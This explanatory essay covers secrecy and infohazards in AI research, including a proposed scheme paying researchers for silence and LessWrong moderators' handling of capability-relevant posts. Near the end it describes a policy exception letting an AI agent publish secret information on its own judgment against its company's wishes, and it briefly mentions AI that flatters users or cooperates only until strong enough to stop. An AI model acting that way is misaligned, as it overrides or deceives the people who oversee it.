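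The date in the exact version is hard to establish because you have to guess when you would have found the idea, and you may want to publish it. Ruthenis also noted that a secret can steer your research without your noticing, so that you "rediscover" the idea and think you found it independently. The rule also binds people who never asked to hear the secret. A reviewer who agrees to confidentiality before reading a result avoids most of these difficulties, because the terms are clear from the start.

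### Paying researchers to stay quiet

Researchers usually get no credit for keeping a result secret, even when publishing it could make their careers. niplav, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a co-author sketched a system called Bad IDEA ("Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists") that would pay people for keeping quiet. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover a long text from its string.

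1. A researcher who discovers a dangerous idea writes a detailed description of it and sends only the hash to IDEA, the organisation that runs the system.
2. IDEA stores the hash without learning what the idea is.
3. If the idea later becomes public, the researcher sends in the description. IDEA calculates its hash and checks that the two match, which shows that the researcher had written the description before making the deposit.
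4. IDEA estimates how dangerous the idea is, pays the researcher and deletes its records.

A researcher can also ask for part of the money before the idea becomes public. IDEA then reads the description, deletes it and keeps the hash.

The payout depends on the danger of the idea (*d*), the time between discovery and claim (*t*), the number of people who found it (*n*) and the probability that somebody would have found it anyway (*p*). niplav wanted to pay more for dangerous ideas and long silences, and less when many people had found the idea, so that nobody would gain by passing it on. Read in line with these aims, the formula is:

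*payout* = *d* × *t* / *n* + *p* × √*d*

Suppose four people found an easily discovered idea with a danger of 100 and kept it quiet for two years. If the idea had an 80% chance of being found anyway, each of them would receive 100 × 2 / 4 + 0.8 × 10, or 58 units of money.

People might look for hazards to collect the reward, so niplav offered a variant that replaces the last term with a penalty, −(1 − *p*) × √*d*, which is largest for ideas that nobody else would have found. The invented cases below compare the two versions.

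| Case | *d* | *t* in years | *n* | *p* | Original payout | Payout with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy idea that four people found | 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 58 | 48 |
| Obscure idea that one person hunted down | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 190 |

The penalty is much too small here. The hunter loses 10 units but still earns nearly four times as much as each person who found the easy idea, mainly because the hunter does not share the reward. The penalty would cancel the reward only if the hunter claimed it within about five weeks. For an idea with a danger of 10,000, this period shrinks to about four days, because the reward grows in proportion to the danger and the penalty only with the square root of the danger. The variant is therefore least effective at deterring people from hunting for the most dangerous ideas.

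The result also depends on the scale, which niplav left open. If IDEA divided all its danger ratings by 10,000, the obscure idea would have a danger of 0.01. The reward would then be 0.02 and the penalty 0.1, so the hunter would owe money. But a hunter who expected to owe money could choose not to send in the description, so a penalty of this kind can do no more than cancel the reward.

Other problems would remain even with a better formula. The hash shows that a researcher had the idea, but not that the researcher told nobody else. Someone who wants to be paid sooner could leak the idea anonymously and then make a claim. IDEA's assessors would also learn every dangerous idea they paid for early, and they could not forget it at will.

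niplav described the equations as rough pointers, the product of four hours of thought and two of discussion. The authors believed that the system would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity, hence the name. They thought it could still be worthwhile for AI capabilities, where people already publish dangerous ideas openly. With the formulas as they stand, that judgement looks too optimistic.

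### What review costs

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy makes research harder. It estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food", useful for helping other people think rather than as solutions. It also expected secrecy to take an emotional toll, since many of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. The company considered adding a trusted friend to some secret projects, who would know the general subject but not the technical details. It saw this partly as a security measure, because a lonely or stressed person is more likely to leak.

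Even a light procedure can stop people from publishing harmless work. One LessWrong commenter, puzzled by how few safety papers a large AI laboratory had released, guessed that its researchers needed approval from somebody important and had decided that getting it was not worth the trouble. The commenter was speculating, but the explanation is plausible, because a researcher bears the whole burden of a review while most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people. An organisation could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for reviewers and letting clearly harmless papers skip review.

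A more serious problem arises when the useful part of a result is also the sensitive part. In a note of 27 May 2026 in *Notes*, Daniel Tan guessed that AI companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish. Much of this work would concern post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, so it would reveal how the companies make their models more capable. Tan suggested that this might explain why an Anthropic post on shaping Claude's motivations contained so little detail, and he called the missing research a huge gap.

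Tan offered no evidence of how large such a warehouse might be. If it exists, safety review may not be the main reason for it, since companies also have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, and under either one, researchers elsewhere may spend months repeating work a company has already finished, or build on a method it has already found to fail. Sharing such results with a few outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement, much as Conjecture planned to do with its private projects, would avoid some of this waste without making the methods public.

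## What have LessWrong's moderators said and done about capability-relevant posts?

LessWrong's moderators usually see a result only when its author submits a post, whereas Conjecture and Anthropic can review results before they leave the company. The moderators do not appear to have a written rule on capability-relevant posts, and their remarks are scattered across about seven years of posts and comments. Some of these remarks are site policy, some explain a decision on one post, and others are only a moderator's personal view.

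### A request to delete a coronavirus post

The moderators' fullest statement on infohazards is *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020), by Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators. In March 2020, a user wanted LessWrong to delete a post that criticised how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was handling the coronavirus, and Pace explained why he disagreed. The decision to leave the post up applied only to that post, and the reasons were Pace's own.

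Pace understood the worry to be that the post might spread and convince people that the CDC was incompetent, and that they might then ignore a later quarantine and some would die. He accepted that lives were at stake but did not think the post could lead to an existential catastrophe. He also thought the criticism was useful because it helped readers decide which official advice to check for themselves. Institutions, he added, are most likely to reform during a crisis. He compared the post to the early work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whose criticism could have reduced donations to some life-saving charities but helped donors find charities that save far more lives.

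The critic replied that the objection had really been about standards. The critic thought the post contained factual errors and encouraged people who knew nothing about the disease to stop listening to the CDC. If so, the errors at least were not infohazards by Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. Pace used the word more loosely and applied it even to arguments with false conclusions.

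Pace would have treated a pathogen design very differently. If somebody posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of the world's population, he would:

1. Move the post back to the author's drafts as a first step.
2. Talk to the author and encourage them to think carefully about the danger.
3. Put the author in touch with people who had studied such risks.
4. Remove the material if the author seemed indifferent to the harm it might do.

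The author could still publish it elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks well in search engines, so Pace thought removal would be worthwhile.

He did not extend this procedure to AI. He believed biosecurity specialists agreed on suppressing designs for pathogens that could kill millions and details of weaknesses that an adversary could currently attack. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement, as the dispute between Leake and Gao showed. But Pace defended the CDC post partly because it could not cause an existential catastrophe, and many people on LessWrong think powerful AI could. His two examples therefore don't show how he would handle, for example, a much cheaper way to train models.

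Pace was also unsure about a case between these extremes, advice on how to escape a mass quarantine. He first wrote that he could imagine removing such advice, but later added that this was less clear than he had thought, since people might give it because they distrusted the government. He said he would need to think more before making a rule.

On AI capabilities, Pace mentioned only possible features. The team had considered letting posts go through several stages of publication, and he had spent time on how LessWrong could support private discussion and vetting of sensitive insights. The team does not appear to have built such a system, which fits Leake's 2024 complaint that none existed.

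Authors can share drafts, however. LessWrong's new editor, introduced in 2026 and described in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, lets them choose whether people with a link can comment on a draft or edit it. This allows a basic form of staged publication, in which a few readers see the result before everyone else. But the author has to find suitable reviewers, and the site provides no procedure for those reviewers to follow.

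### No promise never to delete

The team had already declined to rule out deleting posts. Its guide to personal and frontpage posts listed material that moderators would remove, including, "to a very limited degree", material that seriously threatened the site's long-term values, mission and culture. A reader asked what this meant.

Raemon (Raymond Arnold), a LessWrong organiser since 2011 and a moderator, almost certainly wrote the reply, which appears to date from 2019. It refers to Habryka and another team member, Ruby, in the third person, and a colleague then said that "Ray" had already written what they wanted to say.

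Raemon expected the team to consider such removals extremely rarely and did not want people to worry about writing controversial posts. But the team could imagine cases in which it would regret promising never to delete anything, so it thought that not making the promise was more honest. Raemon acknowledged that this limited how far users should trust the team.

The team added that authors would always keep access to anything it deleted. It also realised that it could usually "unlist" a post instead, so that people could find it only through a link from elsewhere. Unlisting would reduce the attention a risky idea receives but would not stop people from copying the idea or sharing the link.

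This was a statement of site policy, but it concerned deletion in general and did not mention AI capabilities. One commenter suggested a reason to keep the rule vague: a precise list of forbidden material could help hostile users find harmful things the moderators did not know how to detect. Kosoy had a similar worry about a public list of the ingredients still missing for transformative AI. However, a careful author cannot use a vague rule to decide what to post.

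### Promoting a post about an AI overhang

Later in 2020, the moderators had to decide whether to promote a post that might itself speed up AI. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked whether large companies could already build far more powerful systems than anyone had tried, mainly by spending more on computing power. A moderator, apparently Habryka, chose it for curation. A reader then asked what had convinced the moderator that it was not an infohazard. The moderator gave several reasons:

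- If the world was in an overhang, open discussion would help people coordinate.
- Many machine-learning researchers already held this view. Persuading slightly fewer people of it would make little difference, while a good summary could give everyone a shared starting point.
- The post emphasised safety more than the next post on the subject probably would.
- The post had already spread on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and curation would mostly bring it to people concerned about safety.

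The third reason depends on someone else publishing the argument soon. The fourth reason is weaker than it looks, because curating a public post can still create an attention hazard. The fourth also depends on who reads the curation emails. If LessWrong influences the heads of AI companies as much as Lightcone has claimed, some of those readers could act on the argument by buying more computing power.

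Still, curating the post was defensible, because it made a case about spending without explaining a new training method, and its main argument was already familiar in the field. The decision shows that a moderator considered infohazards at least once when choosing what to promote. It did not establish a test for whether a capability-relevant post may appear on the site at all.

### Stricter screening of AI posts

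In spring 2023, as many people were joining LessWrong to talk about AI, Raemon announced heavier moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). New users would need a little karma, the site's measure of approval from other users, before they could vote, and their comments would be hidden by default until a moderator approved them. This was site policy, though Raemon presented many of the details as questions the team was still considering, including how moderation of LessWrong should relate to moderation of the Alignment Forum.

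Guidance in the comments listed opinions about AI first among the topics that would receive much more scrutiny, because there were so many such posts, not because they might be dangerous. Newcomers whose AI posts fell short were advised to do about 16 hours of background reading and spend four hours thinking about one unanswered question before trying again.

This screening would not catch a dangerous result and might favour one. Moderators wanted new users to state their main point clearly, support it well and avoid repeating old arguments. A short post about an original, tested way to train models more cheaply would meet all three standards. It would also score high on Kosoy's scales of concreteness and originality, which are meant to identify dangerous results.

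Authors who submit a post to get a second opinion should not count on it staying private if it is rejected. A draft explanation for rejected users said the team planned to make rejected posts and comments publicly viewable, with some indication of the reason, so that anyone could check the moderators' decisions. Ruby and Raemon later announced a "Rejected Content" section. The moderators could presumably keep a truly dangerous post out of it.

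### Review after publication

Habryka and Gabriel Alfour, of Conjecture, discussed the reasons for the site's approach in a dialogue that appears to date from late 2023. More than a year earlier, Alfour had asked Habryka to delete some comments under a post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI. One comment imitated the post's style in a mock defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Alfour considered some of the comments insulting, but Habryka thought they made a substantial criticism.

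Habryka compared LessWrong to a journal that reviews papers after it publishes them. He thought readers should easily be able to find a response to any clearly wrong claim. He also valued what he called "epistemic range of motion". He thought when a group makes some truths taboo, its thinking about other things suffers too. He would rather let people make an important point clumsily or aggressively than not hear it at all.

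These were Habryka's explanations of how he moderates, and the dispute was about criticism rather than AI capabilities. Reviewing posts after publication suits criticism because a good reply can correct a bad argument. It doesn't suit infohazards because a reply can't make readers forget a working method, so a researcher who relies on LessWrong's readers to catch the danger will find out too late.

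Alfour found the rules hard to predict and asked for one page that set them out. Habryka replied that the team had written a lot about moderation but had nothing very centralised. A moderator has since confirmed that the team doesn't usually write policies in advance.

### Habryka's views on infohazards and alignment research

Two of Habryka's comments seem to conflict. The earlier one, apparently his, comes from the 2020 argument about the CDC post. The critic had claimed that biosecurity experts and effective altruists agreed that people took infohazards too lightly. Habryka strongly disagreed and wished people would talk less about infohazards, particularly when they meant reputational risks. The critic conceded that the term was probably overused for those risks and regretted using it that way.

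In May 2024, Habryka defended part of Leake's argument against publishing AI research. A commenter had asked why making AI more helpful to its users would be bad. Habryka thought the commenter made good points, but he made the strongest case he could against such work.

Habryka distinguished alignment from "short-term intent alignment", which means getting today's systems to do what their users want. He expected catastrophe mainly because many people want to build AGI without making it safe. They could earn enormous sums, while everyone would share the risk. A technique that makes AI more useful helps these people build whatever they want, and the profits attract more investment. Habryka also doubted that such techniques would keep much more powerful systems safe, since a system may flatter its users or cooperate only until it is strong enough to stop. He concluded that progress on short-term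 intent alignment mostly makes the world slightly worse.

The two comments are compatible, since Habryka could think both that people call too many things infohazards and that one popular kind of alignment research does harm. But these are personal views, not instructions to authors. If the moderators enforced the 2024 view, they would have to discourage much of the work on making current models follow instructions, including RLHF. Habryka did not propose this, and it would conflict with his wish to avoid making subjects taboo.

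### An exception for AI agents

LessWrong's most direct written guidance on publishing secrets is for AI agents. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, adopted in March 2025, covers text produced by large language models (LLMs). Under the policy, an AI agent normally needs a human collaborator who puts substantial thought and time into the post and vouches for it, and the post's main author must have an existing human account.

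The policy makes one exception. An agent may submit information without a human collaborator if the information is not widely known and the agent has a "thought-through belief" that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if somebody would prefer to keep the information secret. An agent that is unsure whether the exception applies, or whether the information would do more good than harm, should contact a moderator.

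The exception is more likely to apply to an agent that has no other copies, is at least as advanced as any system known to most experts, and has not been made public. A secret system inside an AI company would fit this description, and it might, for example, have evidence that the company was hiding a serious danger. The policy also doesn't rule out publishing a better training method, though someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would usually not want the agent to do so. The agent has to judge the consequences itself.

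That creates a version of the unilateralist's curse, and the risk would be greatest if thousands of copies had the same information. The preference for agents with only one copy might reduce that risk, although the policy doesn't give this as the reason. An agent can get a second opinion by contacting a moderator, but it would have to realise that it might be wrong.

In 2026, the team changed its rules for people who use AI to help them write. Writers must now put most AI-generated text in labelled blocks, and an automated detector can reject posts that break this rule. In August 2026, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* still included the exception for agents, with a note that the section "remains unchanged". Neither the original policy nor the update restricts what people may write about AI capabilities.

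### What an author in doubt can do

The most prominent entries in *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's index of moderation posts, kept by Raemon and Ravid, cover bans, voting abuse, moderation tools and standards for discussion. None of them is a rule on capabilities or infohazards. Raemon and Ruby have written much of the site's moderation guidance, but neither appears to have said publicly how authors should handle capability-relevant posts, drafts or comments.

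There also seems to be no public case in which moderators removed a post because it would help someone build more powerful AI. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because although the moderators usually explain their decisions, explaining such a removal would draw attention to the information they wanted to contain.

An author who is unsure should therefore settle the question while the post is still a draft, and it is reasonable to ask the moderators. In the discussion of the 2026 rules, one moderator invited authors to message before publishing if they were unsure whether heavily AI-edited text was acceptable. That invitation did not cover infohazards, and the moderators have not promised to assess them, but they might know a suitable expert. The first message should describe the kind of result and its possible effects without revealing the method.

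Sharing the draft can also expose a sensitive method. If the author lets anyone with the link open the draft, a reviewer can give others access by forwarding the link. The new editor also lets AI assistants read and edit drafts through such a link, so an author who uses an assistant this way may be sending the method to the company that runs it.

A commenter might supply a step that the author deliberately left out of a post. Authors with more than 50 karma can moderate comments on their personal blogposts, and those with more than 2,000 can also do so on frontpage posts. They can delete such a comment, but the site's public moderation log shows deletions, so deleting it could prompt readers to look for a copy.
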